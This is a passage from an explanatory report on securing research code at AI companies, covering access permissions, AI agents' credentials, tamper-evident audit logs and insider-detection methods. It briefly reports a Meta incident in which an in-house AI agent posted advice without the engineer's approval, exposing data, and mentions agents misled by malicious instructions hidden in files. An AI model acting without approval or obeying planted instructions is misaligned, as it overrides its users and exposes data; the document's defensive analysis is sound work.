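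The comparison has limits. Hospitals have to make their overrides available to nearly all clinical staff because a patient could die if access were refused. At an AI company, a delay usually means lost time and money, so the company can restrict the override to a few engineers on call. It also has more reason to restrict it, because a repository may contain the company's most valuable research, while a patient's record mainly concerns one patient. Once someone has read that research, a review the next morning cannot undo it.

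Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, argued that designers need to understand how healthcare works before they create an access model for it. The same applies to research. If data researchers use the override to open the same training repository every week, the boundary probably needs redrawing, as it does when two compartments keep sending each other requests.

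### How access outlives its reason

Permissions accumulate because people notice a missing one at once but rarely notice one they no longer need. An engineer who joins a new project every six months, and needs ten more repositories for each, will have access to 60 after three years if nobody removes any. A thief who takes over the account gets access to all of them. Periodic reviews help, but a manager who doesn't recognise a repository's name will often leave the permission in place for fear of breaking something. With an expiry date, the permission ends unless somebody renews it.

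Overly broad groups can give access to people whom nobody considered individually. A busy owner may choose "all engineering" because it works immediately, and every new engineer can then read the repository too. Material can also reach an even wider audience by mistake. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reported that Meta paused a project in June 2026 after employee data became visible across the company. The project, which began in April, collected detailed records of workplace activity to improve Meta's AI systems.

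Copies create a different problem, because a permission usually controls only the original. A researcher's clone stays on her laptop after she loses access to the server. A fork, which is a separate copy of a repository on the server, may have its own access list, and build systems and search tools keep further copies to save time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest measures for such copies at several levels:

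- At ISL2, the company encrypts every device that holds a clone. This protects a lost laptop but not one whose owner is signed in.
- At ISL3, the company can destroy a device's encryption key remotely. It also bans personal devices and nearly all USB drives, and limits screenshots and copying to other programs.
- At ISL4, copies of sensitive data expire on their own, without relying on anyone to delete them.

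These measures make it harder to take a file out of the company, but an insider can still photograph the screen.

Programs often gain access with a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. A person signing in may also need a physical security key, but a program usually presents only its token, so anyone who copies the token can use it. Engineers sometimes paste tokens into code or configuration files, and a token without an expiry date may still work years later, after its creator has left. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend keeping such secrets in a secure store and promptly removing all of a departing employee's access. To do this, the company needs a record of every token the employee created, because some may keep working after the employee's own account is disabled.

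Administrators remain the hardest people to restrict because they maintain the permission system and can often add themselves to any list. Temporary privileges limit how long they can do this, and requiring a second approver makes it harder to do alone. ISL4 adds regular rotation of powerful roles and compulsory time off, during which a substitute may notice an unexplained grant. The company also needs to keep the log of permission changes where its administrators cannot edit it.

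### AI assistants and agents as account holders

AI coding assistants and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software) need permission to read code, and the company has to decide whose permissions each of them uses. If an agent signs in with an engineer's credentials, it can reach everything she can, even if the task needs only one repository. If it has its own account with access to all code, it can leak material from one team to another.

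The second arrangement is tempting because an assistant gives better answers when it can search the whole codebase. A typical system reads every repository in advance, divides the code into short passages and stores them in an index. When an engineer asks a question, the system finds the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Suppose Chen asks how changes to the data mix affect training costs, and the most relevant passage comes from ALPINE's recipe. Unless the search checks her permissions, the model will explain the recipe to her, perhaps in its own words and without naming the file. The repository's log will record only that the indexing program read the file the night before.

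To prevent this, the system must filter the passages before the model receives them. Telling the model to keep ALPINE's work secret is much weaker, because the model already has the text and a cleverly worded question may draw it out. Filtering at this scale is practical, since Pang and colleagues report that a single search often needs tens to hundreds of permission checks. The checks should use current permissions. If they use the access list saved when the file was indexed, someone who has since left the compartment can still find its code.

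The agent should also have limits of its own. A sound rule is that it may read only what both the user and the agent have permission to see:

allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions.

If Chen can read the data, evaluation and tools repositories, and her agent can read data, tools and ALPINE, then the agent can read only data and tools when it works for her. It can't read ALPINE because Chen can't. Its own permissions exclude the evaluation code, so it can't fetch that code even if a malicious instruction hidden in a file misleads it. Zanzibar can express this kind of policy because its rules can define one set as the overlap of two others.

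People other than the user may read the agent's answer. If an ALPINE researcher asks a question in a channel with 40 members, an answer she is allowed to see may reveal the recipe to the other 39. The agent should then use only material that all 40 may see, or reply to her privately. Saved answers also need permission checks. If a system stores a reply written for an ALPINE researcher and reuses it when Chen asks something similar, it bypasses the check on the original file.

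The rule doesn't protect code that an AI coding assistant sends to another company. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using assistants that communicate with outside vendors. A frontier AI company should find this ban easier to follow than most other companies would, because it can run its own models on its own servers.

Agents also make it harder to tell who did something. If Chen's agent uses her credentials and reads 4,000 files in an hour, the log shows that she read them. An investigator can't tell whether Chen, her agent or a thief was responsible, and an insider could blame the agent. If all employees' agents share one account, the log doesn't identify any of the employees. A company can avoid both problems by giving every agent its own identity and logging it with the user, the task and any approval. When one agent starts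 another, the second should keep the original user's identity and receive no more permissions than the first.

Repository permissions depend on the system correctly identifying the user it is serving. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees worried that the company's Muse agent might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. The posts do not establish that this happened. But an agent that confused two users could pass every permission check and still give one person's material to the other.

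An incident at Meta in March 2026 involved a different weakness. The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report, reported that a software engineer had asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reported that an employee followed the inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours engineers could access large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident second-highest on its severity scale. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

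The spokesperson also stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee dealing with it knew it was a bot. A person did take the step that exposed the data, but the agent had posted its answer without the engineer's approval. If Meta had required approval before an agent could post, the engineer could have checked the answer first. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that, according to an employee, other security issues made the incident more severe, so the agent's share of the blame is uncertain.

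Limiting what the agent could read would not have prevented the exposure, which happened because an employee trusted the agent's advice. A human colleague could have given the same bad advice. Requiring a second person to approve any change that opens sensitive data to more people would guard against bad advice from either.

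## Making access logs that cannot be quietly altered

Permissions can't stop an insider from copying a repository she is allowed to read. The access log may then be the company's only evidence, and an administrator could try to delete the entry to hide the copying. A log described as "immutable" has either or both of two protections. Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions for a set period. A tamper-evident log may not prevent changes, but anyone who checks the log can detect them.

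### What an entry needs to contain

A log entry should let an investigator work out who did what without relying on anyone's memory. GitHub, a service that many companies use to store code, lists its log's fields in *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. The table below compares those fields with the parts of a useful entry.

| Part of the entry | Use in an investigation | What GitHub lists |
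|---|---|---|
| Account | Links the act to a sign-in | Username, and the identity from the company's sign-in system |
| Person or agent | Separates a researcher from software working for her | The actor can be a person or an agent |
| Object | Shows which secrets may have leaked | The repository |
| Action | Separates a full copy from a small update | The operation, such as a clone |
| Time | Allows comparison with events such as a resignation | Date and time |
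| Device and place | May reveal a stolen account | Country, and optionally the network address; no device |
| Stated reason | Lets a reviewer compare the access with the task | None |

The reason someone accessed a repository is usually recorded outside the log, in a ticket or an access request. If each log entry includes the ticket or request number, a reviewer can see whether an engineer who asked to fix one failed test went on to copy five repositories.

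GitHub logs each clone of a repository and each fetch, which downloads changes. But it can't log what an engineer reads once the code is on her laptop. GitHub's log can show that Chen downloaded ALPINE's code, but finding out which files she opened would require a log on the laptop itself.

People can also read code without cloning it. GitHub's exports of clone and fetch records leave out anything a user does through a web browser or an API, the interface that programs use. GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) describes a separate feature that logs API requests once a company turns it on. Build systems, backups and AI assistants also hold copies of the code, so each needs its own log.

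GitHub keeps most audit events for 180 days, but it keeps records of clones and fetches, which copy code, for only seven. If an engineer clones a repository on 1 March and resigns on the 15th, GitHub has already deleted the record by the time they resign. Companies that run GitHub's software on their own servers can keep records for longer, but according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*, they have to opt in to logging clones. They must also choose a finite retention period, after which the server permanently deletes the data.

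### Sending entries to another system

The simplest protection is to send each entry, as soon as it is created, to a system that different people administer. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, observe that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one needs little else, because an intruder who takes it over later can't reach the entries it has already sent. The two systems must not share an administrator, because that person could delete both copies.

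GitHub can stream its log to an outside system in this way, which also solves the seven-day problem, but the stream can break. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, a check runs on each stream every 24 hours, and the company's GitHub owners get an email if the setup is wrong. They then have six days to fix it before the log may lose events. Someone with the right permissions can also pause or delete the stream. The person who caused the problem may therefore be among those warned, so the receiving system should raise its own alarm when entries stop arriving. Sending a test entry every minute makes a gap easy to notice, even at night.

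GitHub's delivery method can also produce duplicate entries. A company that controls the source can number its entries in sequence so that the receiver can discard duplicates and spot gaps.

The receiving system can keep the entries on write-once storage. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes something physical, such as a disc that accepts data only once. Paper also works, and they mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Many modern products instead enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, so an administrator with full control of the system may be able to bypass it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, start from the view that it may be impossible to stop a powerful insider from tampering with a log, but a company can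 still insist that the tampering be detectable.

### Hash chains and changing keys

Detection relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same value, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. A hash chain uses this to link every entry to all the earlier ones. If Xᵢ is entry number *i* and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the chain value after that entry is

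Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ).

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an administrator alters entry 500. This changes C₅₀₀, which changes C₅₀₁, and so on to C₁₀₀₀. The administrator can quickly recalculate all 501 values, and the false log will be consistent. The chain therefore gives no protection until somebody else holds one of its values. An auditor who recorded C₁₀₀₀ before the change will find that the new value differs.

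Schneier and Kelsey added a secret key that changes after each entry. The logging machine starts with a key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it calculates a message authentication code (MAC), a check value that only someone with the key can produce, and then replaces the key with a hash of itself:

Zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, Cᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aᵢ).

The logging machine then destroys Aᵢ. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 100 finds only A₁₀₁. To alter entry 40 convincingly, the intruder would need A₄₀, which they can't compute from A₁₀₁ because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The trusted machine has A₀, so it can calculate every later key and check every code. Because each code covers a chain value, checking the last entry's code also checks all the entries before it.

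The method works only if the machine completely destroys each old key. An intruder who arrives after the machine writes an entry but before it destroys that entry's key can still forge that entry. The method also requires complete trust in the other machine, since whoever holds A₀ can forge the whole log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012) note that logs built on shared secret keys do not allow public verification. The method is therefore a reasonable defence against an intruder on one server, but a poor way to convince a court, regulator or other outside party that the company itself hasn't changed the record.

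### Proving that one entry is in the log

An auditor checking one old entry against the latest value in a hash chain has to go through every entry in between. A Merkle tree shortens this check by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, depends on every entry in the log. Crosby and Wallach used such a tree for logs that keep growing.

A similar tree underlies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out its rules and note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data. Their definition has two parts:

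- The root of a log with one entry *d* is H(0 ‖ *d*).
- The root of a log with *n* entries is H(1 ‖ L ‖ R), where L is the root of the first *k* entries, R is the root of the rest, and *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*.

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark whether a hash comes from an entry or from two other hashes. Without them, a forger could present a pair of hashes as if it were a logged entry.

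For eight entries, numbered d0 to d7, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
               /          \
          h0123            h4567
         /     \          /     \
       h01     h23      h45     h67
      /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
     h0  h1  h2  h3   h4  h5  h6  h7
```

Suppose that d5 records Chen's clone of ALPINE's repository, and that an auditor already holds the root. To prove that d5 is in the log, its operator sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The auditor then calculates

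```
h5    = H(0 ‖ d5)
h45   = H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
h4567 = H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
root  = H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)
```

and compares the result with the root on file. If they match, d5 was in the log when the operator produced that root. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor never needs to see the other seven entries.

If an administrator edits d5 to name a different repository, h5 changes, and so do h45, h4567 and the root, while the other 11 hashes stay the same. The root then no longer matches the auditor's copy. The administrator can't repair the proof by sending different values for h4, h67 or h0123, because he would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

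The operator also has to show that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor holds the root from when there were six entries, H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45), and the operator sends h0123, h45 and h67. The auditor can compute the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three, so the first six entries must be the same in both versions. The three hashes form a consistency proof. Laurie and colleagues show that for a log of *n* entries, such a proof never needs more than log₂ *n* + 1 hashes, rounded up.

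Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 2^30 entries, just over a billion, needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that an event was present in a log of 80 million events, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their proof is longer than a bare inclusion proof partly because it contains a second path through the tree, to the newest entry.

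The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, including digitally signing each one. That is about 150 million a day, or 150,000 per employee at a company of 1,000 people. Even with AI agents that read thousands of files an hour, the computing required is unlikely to stop a company from building such a log.

### Why someone outside has to check

These proofs are useful only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach stress this because an operator who knows that a particular root will never be checked can rewrite the entries it covers. After adding entries, the operator therefore signs the new root together with the number of entries and sends the result, called a tree head, to auditors.

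Checking only a sample of tree heads is risky. If auditors check a random 5 per cent, an alteration that conflicts with a single tree head has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected. An alteration made a day after the entry was logged conflicts with 24 hourly tree heads and still has about a 29 per cent chance. An operator who tampers regularly would almost certainly be caught, as Crosby and Wallach rightly note, but an insider may need to hide only one clone of a repository. Sampling is unnecessary because the proofs are small. For a log of a billion entries, a consistency proof every minute adds up to less than 1.5 megabytes a day.

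Even complete checking fails if the operator keeps two versions of the log, one with Chen's clone for the team that runs the repository and one without it for the investigators. Each version is consistent with its own past, so neither group finds anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They leave the mechanisms for detecting split versions outside their specification, so they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

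Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the tree heads they receive. Two tree heads with different roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator has produced two versions of the log. Alternatively, the operator can publish each tree head where everyone will see the same one. Crosby and Wallach suggest a newspaper for a related time-stamping service. Their scheme needs at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt, which is a good reason to choose one from outside the company.

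Such an outside auditor, or witness, can do the job without learning research secrets. It receives each tree head, uses a consistency proof to check it against the previous one, signs it and keeps a copy. An accounting firm could do this. The hashes don't reveal which repositories people read, although the number of entries shows how busy the company is. A company that won't share even that could have its own audit department act as witness, but a senior executive might have authority over both the department and the log.

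Schneier and Kelsey describe a cheaper arrangement in which several logging machines record one another's chain values. An intruder who rewrites one machine's log must also alter the records on the others to hide the change. This helps more against someone who controls a single machine than against an administrator who manages all of them.

Witnesses also help when someone cuts off the end of a log. If an intruder deletes the last ten of 100 entries, the remaining 90 still form a valid log. With Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys, the intruder can't forge new entries after those 90, because he lacks the key for the next position. The trusted machine will detect that the log stops early when it next makes contact. Their method also ends each finished log with a closing entry, which the intruder can't forge at an earlier position. A witness with a signed tree head for 100 entries can detect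 the deletion before there is a closing entry, because a log of 90 entries can't be consistent with that tree head.

This protection covers only the entries included in the latest tree head sent outside the company. If the operator sends one every hour, an administrator has up to an hour to remove an entry before any outsider can prove that it existed. Laurie and colleagues reduce this risk by having the log return a receipt for each item it accepts. The receipt is a signed timestamp that commits the operator to adding the item within a fixed time. A repository server that keeps its receipts can later show that an entry is missing, provided the same administrator can't delete them.

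### False and missing entries

A log can pass every check and still be incomplete or misleading. The most basic problem is an event that no system recorded, perhaps because someone had switched off clone logging or an employee read the code on a colleague's screen. A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is present, but not that every event produced an entry, so the company needs a second, independent record for comparison. If network equipment records a large transfer from the repository server to a laptop when the repository's log shows no clone, somebody should find out why.

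A second record also helps when an attacker controls the source of the entries. Schneier and Kelsey say that once an attacker has taken over a logging machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants. In an email that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey repeated that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Write-once storage has the same limit, because it preserves false entries too. If the repository server sends the entry before it releases the code, an intruder who breaks in through that request can't erase the evidence of it. The intruder would have time to do so if the server wrote its log in batches at the end of the hour.

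If a thief clones a repository from Chen's account, an inclusion proof confirms that nobody has edited the log entry, but not that Chen made the clone. An investigator who treats a tamper-evident log as proof of who acted could accuse the victim. The network address, device and sign-in method belong in the entry from the start because they can help distinguish Chen from the thief.

Even when each agent has its own identity in the log, an entry doesn't show whether Chen told her agent to read the file, or the agent read it on its own initiative or because of a malicious instruction. GitHub has a public preview of tools for monitoring what agents do. For a company's own agents, it would help to link each read to the instruction that started the task and keep that instruction in the same tamper-evident log. Otherwise someone could rewrite the instruction afterwards to make an improper request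 look like the agent's mistake.

### Deleting entries without hiding tampering

A company can't keep every entry forever, because access logs record what named employees do throughout the working day, and privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limit how long an employer may keep personal data. But a lawsuit may oblige the company to keep particular entries for years. Write-once storage makes it harder to meet both requirements, because nobody can shorten an entry's retention period after writing it. A company that locks everything for ten years to be safe may be unable to delete entries when the law requires it.

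If an old entry is removed from a plain hash chain, anyone who starts the calculation before that entry can no longer complete it. In a Merkle tree, the operator can delete a whole branch and keep only its hash. When d0 to d3 expire, the operator erases them but keeps h0123. The proof for Chen's clone still works because h0123 is the only value it uses from that half of the tree.

The auditor needs to know that those four entries had expired. Crosby and Wallach solve this by attaching extra information to each entry and combining it at every level of the tree. A company could attach expiry dates and have each branch carry the latest date below it. If h0123 carries the date 30 June, all four entries should have expired by then, and an auditor in July can accept their deletion. The tree hashes the dates together with the entries, so the operator can't change them later without altering the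 root. This relies on the source setting the right date when it creates the entry.

Keeping the hash of a deleted entry can also reveal what the entry contained. Suppose d4 has expired but d5 must stay, so the operator still needs h4 for d5's proof. Entries follow a predictable pattern, so with 1,000 employees, 2,000 repositories and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 170 billion possible records of a clone on a given date. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second would find the one that matches h4 in under three minutes. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, then destroying the number along with the entry.

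Another approach is to encrypt every entry under its own random key and delete the key when the entry expires. The encrypted entry can stay in place, even on write-once storage, and the hashes still match. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup, and the company's lawyers would have to judge whether the law treats it as deletion.

### Who may read the log

An access log can be as useful to a spy as to an investigator, because its entries connect people to repositories. Anyone who reads it can reconstruct ALPINE's membership list, see which projects have become busy, and pick out the engineers worth recruiting. A company that hides its codewords from most staff but lets every administrator search the log exposes much of what the codewords protect. Crosby and Wallach's design does not provide secrecy, and they expect companies to add encryption.

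In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the logging machine encrypts each entry under a key that it derives from the entry's type and authentication key. The hash chain covers the encrypted entries, so a person can check that the whole log is intact without being able to read it. The trusted machine gives that person keys only for the types of entry they may see. If a company uses compartments as types, an investigator working on SUMMIT can verify every entry but read only SUMMIT's. Someone who requests the key to an ALPINE entry by labeling it SUMMIT gets a key that won't decrypt it.

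Reading the log should create an entry in a log that the reader doesn't administer. On GitHub, only the organization's owners can open its audit log. This keeps the number of readers small, but those readers are powerful administrators whose own actions the log should record. A separate security team that can't change repository permissions can hold the streamed copy instead. An administrator who wanted to open a repository secretly would then need help from someone on that team to hide the evidence.

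## Using the logs to detect and deter improper access

A tamper-evident log is useful only if somebody examines it. A company with 5,000 accounts produces far more entries than people can read, so software has to pick out the few that deserve attention. The better the software does this, the more improper access the company will detect, but staff will be deterred only if they expect their own improper access to be flagged.

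### Fixed rules

The simplest software applies rules that someone has written in advance. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, an account of Google's system for detecting insiders, say that rules work very well against the particular behaviour they target. Three rules suit a company that is protecting research code:

- **Bulk cloning.** The system raises an alert when an account copies more than, say, five repositories in a day. An insider who knows the limit can copy four a day, so the rule should also count copies over a month.
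- **Access around a resignation.** When an employee gives notice, the security team reviews what they copied over the previous months and watches new copying until they leave. Weibao Wang, the former Apple engineer, had allegedly accepted another job more than four months before he resigned, so a review of his last 30 days could have missed most of the relevant period. GitHub's seven days of clone records would be even less use, unless the company had streamed them elsewhere.
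- **Reads across compartments.** The system raises an alert when someone outside a compartment tries to open its repository. Permissions should refuse the request, so a successful read reveals a mistake like the one that let Chen into ALPINE through the night rota.

Detection rules miss any method their writers didn't foresee. Kantchelian and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to maintain a complete and current set of rules, because attackers' methods and the company's own systems keep changing.

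### Comparing people with their usual work

A second approach is to learn what is normal for each account and flag departures from it. The basic version counts actions such as repository fetches. If a researcher usually fetches three repositories a week, a week with 40 stands out. Counting detects large thefts, but often after they have happened, and it can't detect the theft of one valuable file.

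Google's system, Facade, in use since 2018, rates how suspicious individual accesses are. It describes the employee by their colleagues, using records of meetings, code reviews and managers, and the file by the people who have opened it before. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and the less the two lists resemble each other, the more suspicious the access. Google has few real thefts to learn from, so it trains the networks to tell real accesses from invented ones, which it makes by pairing files with the wrong employees.

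Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this training ranks accesses by a quantity called lift. For an access *a* by an employee with background *c*,

lift = P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*) × P(*c*)).

A low lift means the two occur together much less often than they would by chance. A rarely opened file or an employee with an unusual job is not suspicious in itself.

Compartments make an improper request easier to see because they lower its lift. Suppose SUMMIT's researchers make 10 per cent of all reads at the company. If everyone can browse the training code, SUMMIT's researchers might make 5 per cent of the reads of that code, for a lift of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. If they normally get summaries instead, they might make only 0.1 per cent of those reads, for a lift of 0.01. The same visit by Chen to the repository is then 50 times as unusual.

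Google tested Facade on 15 employees who spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, including unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. If analysts had examined ten people a day and recognised every attacker among them, Facade would have helped them catch three or four of the 15. That is a good result in a company of more than 100,000 employees, but at least 11 attackers would have escaped. Kantchelian and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.0003 per cent in their abstract, but this rate applies only to the highest-ranked of 980 attack events.

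Facade takes two steps to make the ten daily examinations worthwhile. It first discards an access if several people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time, since they probably had a shared reason. It then groups each person's remaining accesses by similarity and adds up the highest score from each group. Otherwise, an employee whose browser made 100 near-identical requests would get a higher total score than one who opened three unrelated secrets.

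Facade can't detect misuse of files that belong to a person's own work, which is a serious gap for research. Google relies on other defences for that. Facade also doesn't distinguish between viewing a file and copying it, so an ALPINE researcher who clones ALPINE's repository the week before she leaves would look normal. It doesn't cover AI agents either, which have no meetings or managers that it could use to describe them.

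### Looking for a recorded reason

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that looks for a reason for each access in the organisation's other records, rather than checking whether the access was unusual. If a doctor opened Alice's medical record and the appointments table shows that she had an appointment with him, the software counts the access as explained. An auditor can then concentrate on accesses with no explanation.

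An explanation is a path through the database that starts at the record, passes through other tables and ends at the person who opened it. Alice having an appointment with somebody else would not explain this doctor's access, because the path wouldn't reach him. An AI company could build similar paths from its tickets, code reviews and rotas:

| Path from the repository to Chen | How an insider could exploit it |
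|---|---|
| ALPINE's repository → open ticket → assigned to Chen | Write the ticket herself |
| ALPINE's repository → proposed change → Chen is a reviewer | Volunteer for reviews she doesn't need to do |
| ALPINE's repository → failed training run → Chen is on call | Wait for her turn on the rota |
| ALPINE's repository → earlier read → Chen | Get through one improper read unnoticed |

Fabbri and LeFevre tried the method on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff. Appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same person explained 90 per cent of them. Many of the rest came from people such as nurses, who work with a patient's doctor but have no appointment with the patient themselves. The software therefore identified groups of staff who often opened the same records, and accepted a patient's appointment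 with one member as a reason for access by another. That raised the total to over 94 per cent on the day they used for testing.

Those figures overstate how well the method works, because most of the accesses were repeats and the software accepted an earlier access to a record as a reason for the next one. When someone opened a record for the first time, the appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 per cent of accesses. Adding the groups raised that share considerably, as did adding records of laboratory tests, medication and X-rays. Investigators most need to understand these first accesses, because the software would accept an improper one as a reason for all the later ones. Even if the software explained 94 per cent of all accesses, about 270,000 a week would remain unexplained.

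To check for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre added an equal number of invented accesses, pairing staff with patients at random. With the broadest useful groups, more than 90 per cent of the first accesses that the software explained were real. But random pairings are easy to reject. If an employee improperly looked up a patient of her own department, the software would often find an explanation for the access.

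*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) identifies missing context in the logs and a lack of validated measures as weaknesses of early work in this area. An AI company can supply some of that context by including ticket numbers in log entries. It should accept a ticket as an explanation for access only if someone other than the person using it assigned it, the access falls within its dates, and the amount of copying is plausible. Exploratory research will still be a problem, because a researcher following up an idea may have no ticket.

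### Decoys and marked copies

A company can also plant decoys, or canaries, such as a repository with a tempting name and worthless contents. Because no task requires opening it, an access is a much stronger sign of improper behavior than an access to real code. Another decoy is a fake access token in a configuration file. The token opens nothing, but any attempt to use it raises an alert, even if the thief tries it weeks after cloning the code.

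Decoys still produce false alerts, because search indexers and backup programs open everything and curious employees open things with tempting names. The company can exempt the programs, but if it exempts an AI assistant's account, an insider can read the decoy through the assistant without setting off an alert. Decoys are most useful against someone who has to search for valuable material, such as an outsider with a stolen account, and less useful against an ALPINE researcher who already knows where the recipe is.

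Marked copies can help a company identify who leaked a document. The company gives each reader a version with slightly different wording and records who received which. If a document has ten places where either of two wordings would do, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible versions, enough to give each employee at a company of 1,000 a different one. The marks remain when someone photographs or retypes the document, but a thorough rewrite removes them, and a language model can now do that in seconds. Two insiders can also find the marks where their copies differ by comparing them.

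The mark that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to Chen's copy at ISL4 could work in this way. It suits her summary better than it would suit a repository, because Git identifies each version of the code by a hash of its contents. Engineers with differently marked code would have different histories and couldn't easily combine their changes. A mark also helps only if the copy turns up somewhere the company can examine it, and a competitor that uses a stolen recipe has good reason to keep it private. Even then, the mark, like a log entry, identifies only an account.

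### Why most alerts are false

Improper access is so rare that even accurate software produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that a company has 5,000 accounts, each active on 250 working days, which makes 1,250,000 account-days a year. Five of them involve improper access. The software catches 80 per cent of those five and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent account-days. In a year it produces

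5 × 0.8 = 4 true alerts

and

1,249,995 × 0.001 ≈ 1,250 false ones,

so only about 0.3 per cent of alerts are real.

That is five alerts every working day. If each takes half an hour, they occupy one analyst for about a third of the day. But a real alert comes only about once every three months, after some 300 false ones, and by then the analyst has good reason to expect the next to be false too. Each employee can also expect a false alert about once every four years, so an alert alone is nowhere near enough to justify an accusation.

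Counting whole account-days rather than separate events helps keep the number of alerts down. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company with ten million events a day, where the same 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 alerts daily.

The calculation is easier to adjust using odds. Before any alert, the odds that a given account-day is improper are about 1 to 250,000. An alert multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two rates, 0.8/0.001 = 800, which gives about 1 to 312. Further evidence multiplies them again if it is independent of the first. The table compares some possible improvements, all with assumed rates.

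| Change | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 4 | 0.3% |
| Work records explain 94% of the false alerts and none of the true ones | 75 | 4 | 5% |
| Work records explain 80% of the false alerts and one of the true ones | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| A second, independent signal is also present in 5% of false alerts and 75% of true ones | 63 | 3 | 5% |
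| The second signal is present in 40% of false alerts, because both have a common cause | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |
| The company watches only 150 members of sensitive compartments, who commit three of the five improper accesses | 38 | 2.4 | 6% |

The third row is more realistic than the second because Fabbri and LeFevre's 94 per cent applied to all accesses, while software flags the odd ones, which are less likely to have a routine explanation. Combining signals helps less when they share an innocent cause. A researcher with a deadline can produce both a large clone and a sign-in at 2 a.m., so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. A large clone and an unexplained read in another compartment are less likely to share an innocent cause, so together they are stronger evidence of improper access.

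The last row shows another benefit of compartments. The software is the same, but a group of 150 has far fewer days of innocent activity for it to flag by mistake. However, the company no longer looks for the other two improper accesses.

If the software still caught the same four thefts, it could wrongly flag only about three account-days in a million for half of its alerts to be real. Facade's abstract gives a similar rate, 0.0003 per cent, but for a single event, not for 80 per cent of attacks.

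The result also depends on what the company counts as improper access. If it includes looking at files out of curiosity and finds 500 cases a year, then 400 of 1,650 alerts will be real, or about 24 per cent. Software can therefore earn a reputation for accuracy by finding nosy employees, even if it would be inaccurate at detecting theft.

### Language models as log reviewers

A language model can read tickets, messages and code reviews alongside the log, so it might find reasons for access that no fixed template covers. Anthropic plans to use AI to analyse records of its own development work. Most published evidence on how often AI reviewers are wrong comes from simulated companies.

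Some research on detection software reports accuracy, which is a nearly useless measure for rare events. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, reports that Audit-LLM, a system of cooperating language models, was 93 to 96 per cent accurate on three sets of test logs. In the company with five improper account-days a year, software that never raised an alert would be 99.9996 per cent accurate. If 96 per cent accuracy meant wrongly flagging 4 per cent of innocent days, the company would get 50,000 false alerts a year.

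In *OrgForge-IT*, which reports false alarms separately, Flynt (2026) had ten language models review 51 days of records from a simulated company. Before any wrongdoing began, eight of the models each wrongly flagged one of the 48 innocent staff, or about 2 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 6 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 81 per cent. In a company of 5,000, a 2 per cent rate would mean wrongly flagging about 100 people. A test with only 48 innocent people can't show whether any model's rate is close to 0.1 per cent.

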